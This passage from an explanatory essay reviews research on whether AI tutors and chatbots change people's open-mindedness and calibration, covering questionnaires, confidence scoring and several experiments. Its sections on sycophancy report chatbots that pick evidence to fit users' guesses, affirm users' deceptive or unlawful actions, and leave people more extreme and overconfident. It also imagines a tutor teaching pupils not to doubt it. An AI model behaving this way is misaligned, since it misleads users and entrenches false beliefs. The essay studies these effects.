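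Humility researchers argue that people flatter themselves less when asked about their habits than when asked how humble they are. Self-flattery also matters less when experimenters compare randomly assigned groups, because both groups will flatter themselves about equally. But this reasoning fails if the lesson itself changes which answers sound admirable.

A third doubt is that the items favour some worldviews. Several studies found correlations of around −0.6 between AOT and religiosity, which made religious people look much less open-minded. Stanovich and Toplak traced much of this to how they had worded the items. When an item mentions a "belief", a religious person may think of God, while a secular person may think of something trivial. They admit that everyone who wrote the items was secular, and that they might have noticed the problem sooner if secular people had scored lower.

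Pennycook and colleagues tested the wording by randomly giving 539 Americans either the original AOT-E or a version that said "opinions" instead of "beliefs" and reworded one other item. With both versions, higher scorers tended to be less religious and less conservative, but these correlations were much weaker with the new one.

| | "Beliefs" | "Opinions" |
|---|---|---|
| Average score (0 to 100) | 56.7 | 65.5 |
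| People at or below the midpoint | 43% | 20% |
| Size of correlation with religious belief | 0.42 | 0.20 |
| Size of correlation with traditional moral values | 0.37 | 0.17 |
| Size of correlation with conservative opinions | 0.55 | 0.36 |

Careful wording therefore answers much of the complaint, and the smaller correlation that remains may be real. PsyPost's *Actively open-minded thinking protects against political extremism better than liberal ideology* describes a survey in which AOT and liberalism were moderately correlated but related differently to how people judged contested claims, including some poorly supported ones that the researchers had written to appeal to liberals.

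The wording effect also makes it harder to test tutors. After a term on water pollution, pupils who read "opinions" may think of the pond, while pupils who spent the term on poetry may think of something else. The two classes could then score differently even if they were equally open about any given subject.

A tutor could make a pupil less willing to revise one belief without changing the pupil's general score, and this doubt, already raised, matters most for AI. Research on *myside bias*, the tendency to look for and interpret evidence in favour of what one wants to be true, supports it. According to Stanovich and Toplak, people who show a lot of this bias on one subject don't tend to show a lot of it on another, but some beliefs reliably provoke more of it than others.

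Questionnaire items can be made more specific. *Understanding Critical Thinking in Generative Artificial Intelligence Use* (2025) has a scale for AI users that includes an item on being willing to change one's mind if new information suggests that the AI is wrong. A tester could be more specific still and ask pupils whether a good study would change their minds about the pond. Tom would probably say yes, but his answer would still be a prediction about himself.

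### An AI that taught humility

*General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue* gives the best evidence that talking to an AI can change such scores. In the experiment, 400 Americans filled in a six-item humility scale, talked to GPT-4.1, and filled in the scale again straight afterwards and two weeks later. Half of them talked about intellectual humility, in three four-minute stages. They first recalled what humility involves and put it in their own words, then applied it to given situations, and finally invented situations of their own. The AI's instructions were to keep each message to about 20 to 40 words and end it with a single question. The other participants talked about firefighters, American medical care, or whether cats are better than dogs.

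Scores rose by 0.26 points on the seven-point scale among people who had discussed humility and by 0.07 among the others, a difference of 0.19. The researchers call this a moderate effect (g = 0.46), but they appear to have divided the difference by the standard deviation of people's changes, which was small. The difference is only about a quarter of the standard deviation of starting scores. It is equivalent to each person raising one of their six answers by one step. On a scale from 0 to 100 it is about 3 points, roughly a third of the difference that rewording made to AOT-E scores.

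The researchers also counted the people whose scores rose by more than measurement error could explain. Under the rule above, that meant a rise of at least 0.78 points, or a total of nearly five steps across the six items. Scores rose that much for 14.5 per cent of the humility group and 4.5 per cent of the others, and fell that much for 1 per cent and 2.5 per cent respectively. So the conversation produced a reliable gain in perhaps one person in ten who would not otherwise have had one, while about 85 per cent of those who discussed humility showed no reliable change either way. The average difference between the groups was the same two weeks later.

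The conversation taught participants what the scale measures. The AI's instructions described humility as knowing the limits of one's knowledge, being open to opposing views, and being willing to revise beliefs when the evidence is strong. The scale's six items seem to cover the same three parts, with two on the possibility that one's opinions are wrong, two on the value of different opinions and information, and two on reconsidering when evidence conflicts. A participant who learned only the definition would know which answers a humble person gives, and would probably still know two weeks later. The control group learned nothing about humility, so comparing the groups cannot show whether participants became more humble or only learned the right answers.

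The researchers point out that the gains varied a lot between people, and that rank order was less stable among people who discussed humility (a correlation of 0.80 between the first two tests) than among the others (0.90). They take this as a sign that how some people think really changed. But the scores would look much the same if some participants had taken the lesson in and others had paid little attention.

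The experiment did not measure behaviour. The researchers acknowledge this and argue that no single task isolates a general trait. Someone who is polite in a disagreement may be humble or may dislike conflict, and someone who looks for more information may be humble, curious or anxious. They add that humility scores correlate with behaviours such as seeking information and evaluating arguments. That is true of people who were already humble, but it does not show that raising someone's score makes them do these things more. Similarly, children who do well on a vocabulary test usually know many words, but a child who memorises the test list the night before can raise her score without learning many more words.

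The conversation may still have achieved something. Learning what humility requires may be a first step towards practising it, and someone who has thought of a time she was wrong may be quicker to consider that she might be wrong next time. The experiment doesn't settle this. A better comparison group would learn the same definition and hear the same praise for humility, but without the questions and practice. Both groups would then get evidence against some unrelated belief.

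The scale has another gap that the experiment could not reveal. All six items give higher scores for being ready to change one's mind, and none measures whether someone resists a bad argument. Lena, who changed her belief as much in response to a passer-by's remark as to the test strip, could truthfully give the top answer to every item. The AOT scales are slightly better because a few items specify a *solid* opposing argument or *relevant* information. Stanovich and Toplak note that people can be too flexible, and that flexibility counts as a virtue only because most people have too little of it.

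### Watching what people do

Stanovich and Toplak, who spent 25 years developing scales of actively open-minded thinking (AOT), conclude that a questionnaire cannot replace giving people evidence against a belief they hold. Researchers can observe behaviour in several ways, some of which correlate with questionnaire scores much more strongly than others.

The simplest alternative to a questionnaire is to record which articles pupils choose to read after a lesson. If a tester offers five articles for and five against what they have just learned, she can calculate the share of opened articles that argue against it. This partly answers the objection about curiosity, because a curious pupil will read more on both sides. But a zealot who studies opposing views to win converts could still appear open-minded.

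A second method is to ask people for every reason they can think of on each side of a question. Most people list more reasons for their own view, and the difference between the two counts is a measure of bias. Stanovich's group found no correlation between this difference and AOT scores. Another of their studies measured bias both in listing reasons and in judging evidence, and found that neither correlated significantly with AOT or with how much people enjoy thinking. Lists also depend on what people know, so a badly informed pupil will list few objections even if she is open-minded.

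In a third kind of test, people rate the strength of arguments on both sides, and a biased person gives higher marks to arguments she agrees with. In American studies, AOT scores differed somewhat between the political parties, but people with high scores were no more even-handed than others. One study found that liberals and conservatives with high AOT scores disagreed more about climate change than those with low scores. A later study did not find that high scorers disagreed either more or less.

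These results seem to clash with the group's 1997 finding that AOT predicts how well people judge the quality of arguments. Stanovich and Toplak explain the difference by separating ordinary beliefs from convictions. People often accept a faulty argument because its conclusion is true, as in "living things need water, roses need water, so roses are living things." Open-minded people are better at spotting such mistakes, which are easy to admit. Convictions carry emotion and are part of how people see themselves, and AOT scores don't predict who will be fair about them.

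Pupils' belief that a village pond is clean is an ordinary one, and their AOT scores might predict quite well how they respond to a test strip. If a tutor closed the question by making it a matter of loyalty, the belief would become a conviction, and the questionnaire would fail to identify the pupils the tester most needs to find.

It can be reasonable, though, to rate a study more highly when it agrees with what one already believes. Suppose a pupil is 90 per cent sure that the pond is clean. She also believes that four in five studies are always right, and that the rest are worthless and report "polluted" half the time, whatever the truth. If a study reports that the pond is polluted, she should think there is a 56 per cent chance that it is worthless. If it reports that the pond is clean, the chance is 12 per cent. So here too, a tester should compare groups that start with similar credences.

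Another approach is to ask people to explain the other side's view so well that its supporters mistake them for a fellow supporter. *The Ideological Turing Test* proposes this as a behavioural measure of open-mindedness and perspective-taking. It would identify people who can't engage with an opposing view, but again a well-read but dogmatic person might pass.

The closest test of whether AOT scores predict changes of mind comes from the AI debunking research. Costello and colleagues reanalysed data from one of the 2024 conspiracy experiments, in which 623 people had answered six AOT items about 12 days after their conversations. Each extra standard deviation of AOT was associated with a debunking effect about 3.7 points larger, though people one standard deviation below the average still moved by about 12 points. The association was statistically significant (p = 0.009), but a Bayesian analysis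 found the data about equally likely with or without it (Bayes factor 1.09, where 1 favours neither side). So AOT scores may predict who changes their mind in response to evidence, but not strongly enough to replace giving people evidence and seeing whether they do.

### Before and after using AI

No study appears to have given people an AOT scale before and after a period of ordinary AI use. The debunking data come closest. The researchers didn't measure AOT beforehand, but they randomly assigned people to debate their theory or discuss something else, so the two groups should have started out alike. Twelve days later, the groups' AOT scores differed by only 0.04 standard deviations, and the margin of error makes a gap of more than about 0.2 unlikely. Nearly equal shares of the two groups returned, so dropouts probably don't explain the similar scores.

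Six items about opinions in general would probably not detect a loss of open-mindedness confined to the conspiracy theory, so this result gives little reassurance that the AI had no such effect.

Two other studies used a general questionnaire on critical thinking. In *Toward sustainable aesthetic education*, 31 students who worked with generative AI gained 3.8 points on average, while 32 others gained 0.9. The trial was small, and its scale measures more than openness. *Associations between generative AI usage orientations and critical thinking disposition* surveyed Chinese college students with 11 items, seven on openness to new ideas and four on sceptical habits such as checking sources. Because the researchers surveyed students only once, they could not tell whether using AI changed the students or different students used it differently. They also found that the openness and scepticism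 items were hard to separate in their sample. If that holds more widely, such a questionnaire would be hard to use to distinguish a student who is open and careful from one who accepts whatever she reads.

A questionnaire is still useful over longer periods, because months of talking to an AI could change someone's whole outlook in a way that one conversation would not. Humility scores are stable enough without any intervention that measuring them at the start would help researchers detect quite small shifts. But researchers would need to check what the AI had said about open-mindedness. An AI tutor that praised open-mindedness in every lesson could raise its pupils' scores while teaching them that no sensible person doubts what it says about the subject.

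## Does confidence still match accuracy after learning with an AI?

A pupil can learn which answers to a questionnaire sound open-minded without becoming more open-minded. Calibration, the match between confidence and accuracy, is harder to fake. Psychologists test it by asking people factual questions, recording how sure they are of each answer, and marking the answers. Koch (2026) gives the usual standard in *Beyond the Steeper Curve*, a review of research on AI and self-assessment. A perfectly calibrated person who says she is 70 per cent confident is right about 70 per cent of the time.

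Calibration matters for openness because someone who is surer than she should be has little reason to check her answer and, under Bayes' rule, needs more evidence to change her mind. A tutor that inflates pupils' confidence could therefore make their beliefs harder to revise, even if the pupils were still willing to listen.

### Two learners with the same overconfidence

After a lesson with an AI tutor, Ruth answers ten questions. She says she is 85 per cent sure of every answer, and she gets six right. Her signed overconfidence is her average confidence minus the percentage she got right:

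signed overconfidence = 85 − 60 = +25 points

A negative number would mean that she was underconfident.

Omar also gets six right with an average confidence of 85 per cent, so he is overconfident by 25 points too. But he was 95 per cent sure of each answer he got right and 70 per cent sure of each one he got wrong. If he looks up every answer he is less than 90 per cent sure of, he will find all four mistakes, whereas Ruth can't tell which of her answers to look up.

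Unlike Ruth, Omar has metacognitive sensitivity, which means he is surer when he is right than when he is wrong. Researchers usually measure this with the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a person was surer of a randomly chosen right answer than of a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. Omar's AUC is 1 and Ruth's is 0.5, which is no better than chance.

The Brier score reflects both qualities. It is the average squared gap between a person's confidence in each answer and the result, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0, so lower is better. Ruth's score is (6 × 0.15² + 4 × 0.85²) ÷ 10, or 0.30. She would have scored 0.25 by saying "50 per cent" every time. Omar's score is 0.20.

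Researchers often split the Brier score into parts:

Brier score = reliability − resolution + (share right × share wrong)

Reliability is the calibration error, calculated separately at each level of confidence, and 0 is perfect. Resolution is higher when people's accuracy differs more between those levels.

| | Ruth | Omar |
|---|---|---|
| Signed overconfidence | +25 points | +25 points |
| Reliability (0 is best) | 0.06 | 0.20 |
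| Resolution (higher is better) | 0 | 0.24 |
| Brier score (0 is best) | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| AUC | 0.5 | 1 |

Omar's reliability is worse than Ruth's, because he was never right when he said 70 per cent. Ruth could correct her calibration by saying 60 per cent every time, but she still wouldn't know which answers to doubt. A tester who reported only one of these numbers could rank either learner higher, depending on which number they chose.

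Ten questions are too few to judge a real learner, because luck can easily change a score by one or two answers (10 or 20 points). *Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration* (2026) notes that estimating one person's miscalibration often takes 100 questions or more.

### Guessing one's score with a chatbot at hand

In *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser*, Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2024) gave 246 people in the United States 20 logical reasoning problems from the Law School Admission Test. ChatGPT-4o appeared beside each problem, and participants had to send it at least one message before answering. They rated their confidence in each answer, and at the end they guessed how many of the 20 they got right.

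On average, the people using ChatGPT got 13.0 problems right and thought they had got 16.5. In an earlier study, 3,543 people tried the same problems without AI and got 9.5 right on average. The researchers fitted a statistical model to both samples and found that the tendency to overrate oneself was about twice as strong with ChatGPT. But the two samples came from different studies, and the question about people's scores was worded slightly differently.

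The second experiment had its own control group. The researchers promised a small bonus for accurate guesses, to give people a reason to think about how well they had done.

| | With ChatGPT (245 people) | Without AI (207 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Problems right, out of 20 | 13.3 | 9.7 |
| Problems they thought they got right | 17.1 | 13.6 |
| Overestimate | 3.8 | 3.9 |
| Average confidence in right answers | 86% | 78% |
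| Average confidence in wrong answers | 83% | 73% |
| AUC | 0.62 | 0.61 |

In this experiment, people with ChatGPT scored higher and estimated their own scores higher by nearly the same amount, so they overestimated themselves about as much as people without it. Aalto University's statement about the research is titled *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance*, but the evidence for a larger overestimate with AI comes from the first experiment's comparison with an outside sample.

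Both groups were poor at telling their right answers from their wrong ones, and AI made little difference to this. In the first experiment, 36 of the 246 participants did no better than chance. ChatGPT did change how confident people were. They were 83 per cent sure of their wrong answers, and someone that sure is unlikely to check them again.

It is not clear whether people were overrating themselves or ChatGPT. In the first experiment, participants guessed afterwards that ChatGPT alone would have got 17.7 problems right, but it averaged 13.7 over 100 attempts. About 59 per cent described relying on it heavily, often by pasting in the question and accepting the answer. Their guesses about their own scores may have depended more on how much they trusted ChatGPT than on how well they thought they understood the problems. Someone who trusted ChatGPT might revise many beliefs at once on learning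 how often it is wrong, whereas someone who trusted her own reasoning would not.

People who reported more technical knowledge of AI overestimated their scores slightly more in both experiments, though the correlations were only about 0.2 and the researchers did not test anyone's knowledge.

These participants were using AI to solve problems, and nobody tested them afterwards on what they had learned. Koch combines the results with research on learning to argue that AI separates people's output from their understanding, and that people judge themselves by the output. That would explain why a learner feels competent after reading a fluent answer. The second experiment gives reason for caution, because the control group had no AI output to judge themselves by and their self-assessments were just as inaccurate.

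### Evidence chosen to fit a guess

Overconfidence can also grow during a conversation if the AI is sycophantic, meaning that it tends to agree with the user's stated view at the expense of accuracy. Batista and Griffiths (2026) argue in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* that sycophancy can mislead even someone who reasons perfectly, because it affects which evidence they see.

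The village pond illustrates their argument. A pupil is 60 per cent sure that the pond is clean, but it is polluted. She tells a chatbot what she thinks and asks for results from the usual test strips, which show the right colour 80 per cent of the time. A neutral chatbot would pass on whatever results came in, which would be mostly red. A sycophantic one would pass on the results she would expect if the pond were clean, which are mostly white.

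Each white strip multiplies her odds that the pond is clean by four. She started at 1.5 to 1, so three white strips raise her odds to 6, 24 and then 96 to 1. Her confidence rises from 60 per cent to 86, 96 and then 99 per cent, but the pond is still polluted. She applied Bayes' rule correctly at every step. Her only mistake was to assume that the chatbot chose the results without regard to her opinion. If she had known how it chose them, she would have given each strip a likelihood ratio of 1 and stayed at 60 per cent.

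Batista and Griffiths also prove that such evidence does not move a population towards the truth:

average belief after the evidence = average belief before it

Suppose the pond is polluted, but 100 pupils are each 60 per cent sure that it is clean. Batista and Griffiths assume that people state guesses in proportion to their beliefs, so 60 pupils tell the chatbot "clean" and 40 tell it "polluted". The chatbot then shows each pupil one strip chosen to suit the guess. Of the 60 who said "clean", 48 see a white strip and 12 see a red one. Of the 40 who said "polluted", 8 see white and 32 see red. The 56 pupils who saw white are now 86 per cent sure that the pond is clean, and the 44 who saw red are 27 per cent sure. Their average is still 60 per cent, as it would be if the pond were clean. If the chatbot had passed on real results, 80 pupils would have seen red and the average would have fallen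 to 39 per cent.

Individual pupils' beliefs do change. If each pupil sticks to her first guess and keeps asking for results, about 60 will become almost certain that the pond is clean and about 40 almost certain that it is polluted, whether or not it is. United Nations University's *The echo chamber in your pocket* describes another model of an ideal Bayesian reasoner, who falls into "delusional spiraling" because she proposes a bolder version of her idea each time the AI agrees.

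Batista and Griffiths tested their argument with a game that the psychologist Peter Wason devised in 1960. They told 557 people that the numbers 2-4-6 obeyed a hidden rule. In each of three rounds run by a chatbot, GPT-5.1-Chat, participants saw a sequence, guessed the rule, and rated from 0 to 100 how likely their guess was to be right. The rule was only that all three numbers had to be even, though someone who sees 2-4-6 may well think of even numbers that go up by two.

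The researchers gave the chatbot different instructions for different groups:

| How the chatbot chose its examples | Found the rule | Change in confidence over the game |
|---|---|---|
| Random even numbers, whatever the guess | 29.5% | −56.8 points |
| Examples that contradicted the guess | 14.1% | −20.6 points |
| Examples that fitted the guess | 8.4% | +9.5 points |
| No instructions about examples | 5.9% | +5.4 points |

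The chatbot with no special instructions had about the same effect as the one the researchers told to confirm people's guesses. About 94 per cent of its users ended with the wrong rule, and they were, on average, more confident than when they began. It could do this without telling them anything false, because a sequence such as 8-10-12 does obey the real rule.

The confidence results are stronger than the discovery results. There was no statistically significant difference in how often people discovered the rule between those who saw examples that fitted their guesses and those who saw examples that contradicted them, but the effects on confidence differed by about 30 points. Random examples may have worked best because they ruled out more wrong guesses. The sequence 2-8-14 disproves "up by two" but not "rising even numbers", while 8-2-14 disproves both. The comparison may be somewhat skewed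 because more people dropped out of the random group, where 16 per cent gave no final confidence rating, against 2 per cent of those whose examples fitted their guesses. The results may also not carry over to beliefs people care about, since few people care much about a rule for three numbers.

*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) tested political topics, which people do care about. Across three experiments, 3,285 people discussed these topics with one of four language models. Brief conversations with a sycophantic chatbot made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain, while conversations with a chatbot that challenged them did the opposite. The sycophantic chatbots' one-sided facts caused the change in attitudes, and their validation made the conversations more enjoyable. This fits Batista and Griffiths' account, which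 attributes the harm to the selection of evidence. In their game, a fifth group used a chatbot that praised players' thinking, and 11.8 per cent of that group found the rule, more than with the ordinary chatbot.

Political attitudes can't be marked right or wrong, so the rise in certainty is not overconfidence of the kind Ruth showed. Rathje and colleagues also found that users of sycophantic chatbots became more inclined to rate themselves better than average on traits such as intelligence and empathy, which is closer to that kind of overconfidence. The research had not been peer reviewed when PsyPost reported it in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are better than average*.

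Accuracy is also hard to score in quarrels. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that 11 leading models affirmed users' actions 49 per cent more often than other people did, even when the users described deceiving someone or breaking the law. In experiments with 2,405 people, a single conversation with a sycophantic AI left participants more convinced that they were in the right and less willing to repair the relationship. Some of them may have been in the right, but the experiments could not determine which.

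### Different designs, different confidence

An AI's effect on confidence depends a good deal on its design. *Confidence Without Competence in AI-Assisted Knowledge Work* (Eleftheriou, Pallis and Constantinides, 2026) compared an ordinary chatbot with three versions meant to make students think harder. Each of the 85 participants, all at European universities, used one of the four to learn an academic concept and solve a logic puzzle. Those with the ordinary chatbot felt that they understood a lot but learned the least. Guided hints produced the largest learning gains. In interviews beforehand, students had asked for something like talking to a better-informed version of themselves. The chatbot that offered "future-self explanations" brought perceived understanding closest to actual understanding, but it took more work to use.

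With about 21 people per version, these comparisons are only suggestive. Still, a developer who chose the version with the best test scores would have picked the hints, even though students judged how much they had understood more accurately with another version.

In a much larger experiment, people underrated themselves. In *Designing Against Deskilling*, Maier, Schwabe and colleagues (2026) had 704 adults in Britain practise ten fraction problems and then take a six-question test without AI. Some practised alone, and the rest had an AI assistant that gave the complete answer only if they asked for it. Some of those with the assistant also received metacognitive feedback after each problem, meant to help them judge their own understanding. It described how much help they had asked for, what that meant for their practice, and what to watch for in the next problem. Others earned fewer points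 if they asked for more help, and another group had both the feedback and this scoring rule.

The feedback roughly halved the odds that someone would ask for a complete answer and raised the odds of getting a test question right by about half. It did not detectably improve how accurately people judged themselves. Participants predicted their scores just before the test, and on average each group scored 0.53 to 0.93 of a question higher than it had predicted, which is 9 to 16 percentage points of underconfidence. The groups did not differ significantly in underconfidence (p = 0.219) or in AUC (p = 0.662).

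Several things could explain why these people underrated themselves when the law-test participants overrated themselves. The law-test participants were guessing how they had done with help, while these people were predicting how they would do without it. These people had also seen the correct solution after every practice problem, so they knew about their mistakes. Most of them made little use of the assistant. In the group that had it without feedback or a points penalty, 39 per cent asked for a complete answer at least once.

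The six-question test was too short to measure sensitivity well. Someone who gets every question right has no wrong answers to compare them with, so her AUC can't be calculated. The lack of a detectable difference therefore doesn't rule out a modest effect of AI on how well people's confidence distinguishes their right answers from their wrong ones.

*Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration* describes an attempt to teach calibration directly with an AI. 300 novices looked at pictures of white blood cells and judged the probability that each was cancerous. They learned the right answer for each of the first 100 pictures. They then practised with an AI that was right 94 per cent of the time and gave its judgement after theirs. Finally, they judged 120 new pictures without the AI or any feedback, and a better Brier score gave them a better chance of a $4 bonus.

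Everyone saw predictions from the same AI, in one of three forms. One group saw its original probabilities, which were cautious for such an accurate system because the researchers had trained it on human judgements. A second group saw probabilities adjusted to match its real accuracy, so they were often close to 0 or 100 per cent. The third saw its verdicts without probabilities.

Only the cautious display improved people's calibration on the final test. That group's calibration error, measured as reliability, fell from about 0.06 to 0.04, while the other two groups' stayed about the same. At the start, when a typical participant in the cautious group said 90 per cent, the cell was cancerous roughly 68 per cent of the time, based on the curve the researchers fitted to the answers. By the end, it was cancerous about 77 per cent of the time. All three groups became slightly more accurate, with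 no clear difference between them.

A less accurate statement of the AI's confidence could teach novices better because they were right only about 70 per cent of the time. The certainty that suited a system with 94 per cent accuracy was far too high for them, so a novice who copied it would become more overconfident. Most of the gain probably came from people lowering their confidence in every answer, as if Ruth had learned to say 60 per cent every time, since there was little sign that they had become better at telling hard cells from easy ones.

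People seem to pick up an AI's confidence even when nobody is trying to teach it. Koch describes an experiment by Li and colleagues in which participants' confidence in their own judgements moved towards the confidence an AI expressed, and stayed there after the AI was removed. Koch also cites a finding that longer explanations made people surer of an AI's answers but no better at spotting the wrong ones. So two tutors could teach the same facts and leave pupils with different degrees of confidence because one sounded surer or wrote more.

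### A calibrated class that never revises

Overconfidence after a lesson is a warning sign, but good calibration is weak evidence of openness. Suppose a class judges 100 ponds that all look as promising as the one in the village, and 90 of them are clean. The pupils say "90 per cent" for each pond, so they are perfectly calibrated. They then test every pond and, as before, 18 of the 26 with a red strip are clean, as are 72 of the 74 with a white one. The pupils ignore the strips and still say "90 per cent" for each pond, so they remain perfectly calibrated.

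Over all 100 ponds the pupils are still perfectly calibrated, even though they ignored the evidence. A tester can see the problem only by separating the ponds by strip colour. On ponds with red strips, the pupils say they are 90 per cent confident but are right 69 per cent of the time, so they are overconfident by 21 points. On ponds with white strips they are underconfident by about 7 points, and the two errors cancel out over the full set. Their Brier score is 0.090, against 0.075 for a class that updated correctly, a difference that a tester could easily miss.

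Calibration can therefore help to detect a closed belief if researchers measure it after counter-evidence arrives, and separately for the cases where it arrived. This is close to measuring responsiveness, but researchers don't have to know the likelihood ratio of each strip, because they can count how often the ponds with red strips turned out to be clean.

Calibration is also measured across many judgements, so it can miss a single belief that has become closed to revision. A woman who is right nine times out of ten when she says she is 90 per cent sure can still be well calibrated if she refuses to look at a photograph that contradicts her about one particular owl, because one judgement hardly affects her average.

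An overconfident person, however, may revise readily. In Batista and Griffiths' game, the confidence of people who saw random examples fell by an average of 57 points. The lowest possible rating was 0, so their first ratings must have averaged at least 57, although seven in ten of them never found the rule. They had been far too sure, but they changed their minds within two rounds. The most certain participants in Kovach and colleagues' photograph experiment also revised the most when the advice contradicted them.

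Overconfidence and resistance to advice sometimes go together. Koch describes a study of 249 people in which those who overestimated their own competence tended to discount AI advice that they should have accepted. But a tester could not assume that every overconfident person would do this.

The measure also requires questions with settled answers. A researcher can ask about fractions, ponds and blood cells, or about events that will have happened by a known date. Debates over the minimum wage or abortion have no agreed answer to compare confidence with, so calibration can't be measured directly on the subjects where people most fear indoctrination. A researcher could test pupils on settled facts within such a subject, such as what the minimum wage was in a given year, but a pupil who is well calibrated on those facts may still be unwilling to reconsider their view of the policy.

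### When contrary evidence never arrives

Sycophancy can keep people from seeing evidence against their beliefs, and none of these scores can detect this. The players who talked to the ordinary chatbot probably started out as willing to revise their guesses as those who saw random examples, since the researchers assigned people to groups at random. But hardly anything they saw conflicted with their guesses, so they had little reason to revise them. An extra round with a sequence such as 14-2-8 would have tested whether they were still willing after three rounds of agreement.

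Such a person is badly informed, not closed-minded, like the man whose website settings had hidden the bad reviews of his walking route. But her belief is in effect closed, because it will not change while she gets her information this way. If a tester gives her counter-evidence and she responds well, the score will be correct, but it will not predict what happens when she goes home and asks the chatbot again.

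Her willingness may not be enough even when counter-evidence arrives. The pupil who saw three white strips is 99 per cent sure that the pond is clean. If she sees real results and responds perfectly to each one, it takes four red strips to bring her down to 27 per cent. A classmate who had stayed at 60 per cent would get there after one. Both would score 1 for responsiveness, yet after three red strips the first pupil would still believe that the pond was probably clean. Telling her how the chatbot had chosen its results would help more than another strip, because she would then stop counting the white ones as evidence.

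Confidence also makes people less likely to look for contrary evidence. *Boosting metacognition in entangled human-AI interaction to navigate cognitive-behavioral drift* (2026) argues that users who feel confident or reassured tend to narrow their questions and let the AI verify information. A user can quickly check an AI's neutrality by asking opposite questions. Batista and Griffiths point out that someone who asks a chatbot whether films are getting longer, and then whether they are getting shorter, is likely to get an affirming reply both times. But people won't think to ask the second question unless they already suspect the chatbot.

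Rathje and colleagues found that participants generally saw sycophantic chatbots as unbiased and chatbots that challenged them as highly biased, and preferred talking to the sycophantic ones. If people treat disagreement as a sign of bias, they have a reason to dismiss contrary evidence when they encounter it, and they may become unwilling to reconsider beliefs that had only gone unchallenged before.

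## Can people judge for themselves once the AI is gone?

Willingness to hear objections does little for someone who can't tell a good objection from a bad one. Suppose a woman has checked every doubtful news story with the same chatbot for a year. She doesn't mind being wrong, and she drops a story at once if the chatbot tells her it is false. But when her brother shows her a court record that contradicts another story, she can't judge it herself and asks the chatbot, so only the chatbot can change her beliefs. Battaly's definition of closed-mindedness includes inability to engage with relevant alternatives, and a test in which the AI itself supplied the counter-evidence would not detect this woman's inability.

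Believing things on authority is fine. A patient who trusts her doctor's diagnosis can still notice that the treatment isn't working, or ask another doctor. The chatbot user's problem is that she also relies on the chatbot to decide what counts as a reason to doubt it.

Researchers can look for this by comparing how people respond to a correction from the AI with how they respond to one from someone else. They can also measure unaided judgement, meaning how well a person judges new cases once the AI is no longer available.

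### The same correction from two sources

Suppose an AI tutor has left a class 90 per cent sure that the village pond is clean. A survey of the pond's insects then suggests, with a likelihood ratio of 4, that it is polluted. Half the class reads about the survey in a message from the tutor, and the other half reads the same words in a message from a biology teacher. Under Bayes' rule, everyone's confidence that the pond is clean should fall to 69 per cent.

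A second class learned the same material from a textbook, and the tester splits it in the same way. The results might look like this:

| How the class learned | Who sent the correction | Belief afterwards | Responsiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI tutor | AI tutor | 70% | 0.97 |
| AI tutor | Biology teacher | 85% | 0.33 |
| Textbook | AI tutor | 80% | 0.58 |
| Textbook | Biology teacher | 80% | 0.58 |

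The pupils who learned from the AI look very open to revising their beliefs when the AI corrects them and fairly closed when the teacher does. The gap of 0.64 measures how much their willingness to revise depends on who corrects them.

The textbook class provides a comparison because pupils may have good reason to give the tutor's report more weight than the teacher's. If the tutor reads insect surveys more reliably, pupils in both classes should favor its report. Only the extra gap in weight in the AI-taught class is an effect of the lessons. The tester should also ask beforehand how often pupils think each source gets such things right, because the lessons may have given them good reasons to trust the tutor more.

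As in other tests of openness, the tester should include a weak correction, such as a passer-by's opinion that the pond looks dirty. Pupils who accept that opinion from the tutor but reject the insect survey from the teacher are judging by who is speaking rather than by the evidence.

No published study appears to have tested whether people will still listen to anyone else after an AI has influenced their beliefs. When researchers corrected conspiracy beliefs that an AI had encouraged, they used another AI, so their results can't answer this question. There is more research on unaided judgement.

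### Four weeks of judging the news

Rani, Danry and colleagues (2026), in *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment*, asked people to tell real news from fake over a month. They recruited 105 adults in the United States and Britain, of whom 67 remained after 28 dropped out and 10 failed attention checks.

Each person took part in three sessions, two weeks apart. In each session they saw four pictures with headlines, two real and two fake, and said whether each was real and how confident they were. They then discussed each item with GPT-4o for up to nine rounds and judged it again. Finally, they judged four new items without the AI.

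The real items included a photograph of the wreckage of T.W.A. Flight 800, which investigators had reassembled in a hangar on Long Island. The fakes used AI-generated pictures, including one presented as a meeting in Davos about "further exploitation of global financial systems". The researchers drew 55 items at random and removed the six that their AI got wrong, leaving 49.

The researchers adapted the AI's instructions from the experiments on debunking conspiracy theories. They told GPT-4o to act as an expert on news forensics and AI-generated images, and to persuade people to align their beliefs with the truth about each item. They also gave it the results of a web search on the headline. They asked it to use simple language and hold conversations that let people reflect on their beliefs, but did not ask it to teach anyone how to spot a fake.

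In one published conversation, a participant began 60 per cent confident that the Davos item was fake. The AI explained what the World Economic Forum does, who founded it and what it has achieved, and the participant's confidence rose to 75 per cent. The participant learned about the Forum but not how to recognise a generated picture.

The AI was good at correcting people. Those who had judged an item wrongly changed their answer in 81 per cent of conversations, while those who had judged it correctly kept their answer in 99 per cent. Accuracy rose by an average of 21.3 percentage points. (The paper's abstract gives this as 21 per cent.)

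People judged new items alone straight after these conversations, and their accuracy was 15.3 percentage points lower in week four than in the first session. Nearly all of the decline was on fake items, where accuracy fell by about 13 points every two weeks, while accuracy on real items hardly changed. People seem to have become worse at telling the two apart, because if they had only become more inclined to answer "real", they should have got more of the real items right.

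### What a group without AI would have shown

Rani and colleagues acknowledge that they had no comparison group doing the same task for four weeks without AI, so we can't tell how much of the decline the AI caused. By the third session, people may have been bored. They may also have been tired, because the new items came at the end of a 40-minute session, after four conversations. With only 49 items, some sessions may also have included harder fakes than others.

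The judgements people made at the start of each session are a better measure of lasting skill, because they came two weeks after the previous conversation and before anyone was tired. Scores on these judgements fell by 6.8 points between the first session and the last, but the confidence interval ran from a fall of 15.3 points to a rise of 1.7, so the change could be due to chance. Rani and colleagues suggest that the larger fall in scores after the conversations came partly from short-term dependence on the AI or from tiredness, and that people partly recovered between sessions.

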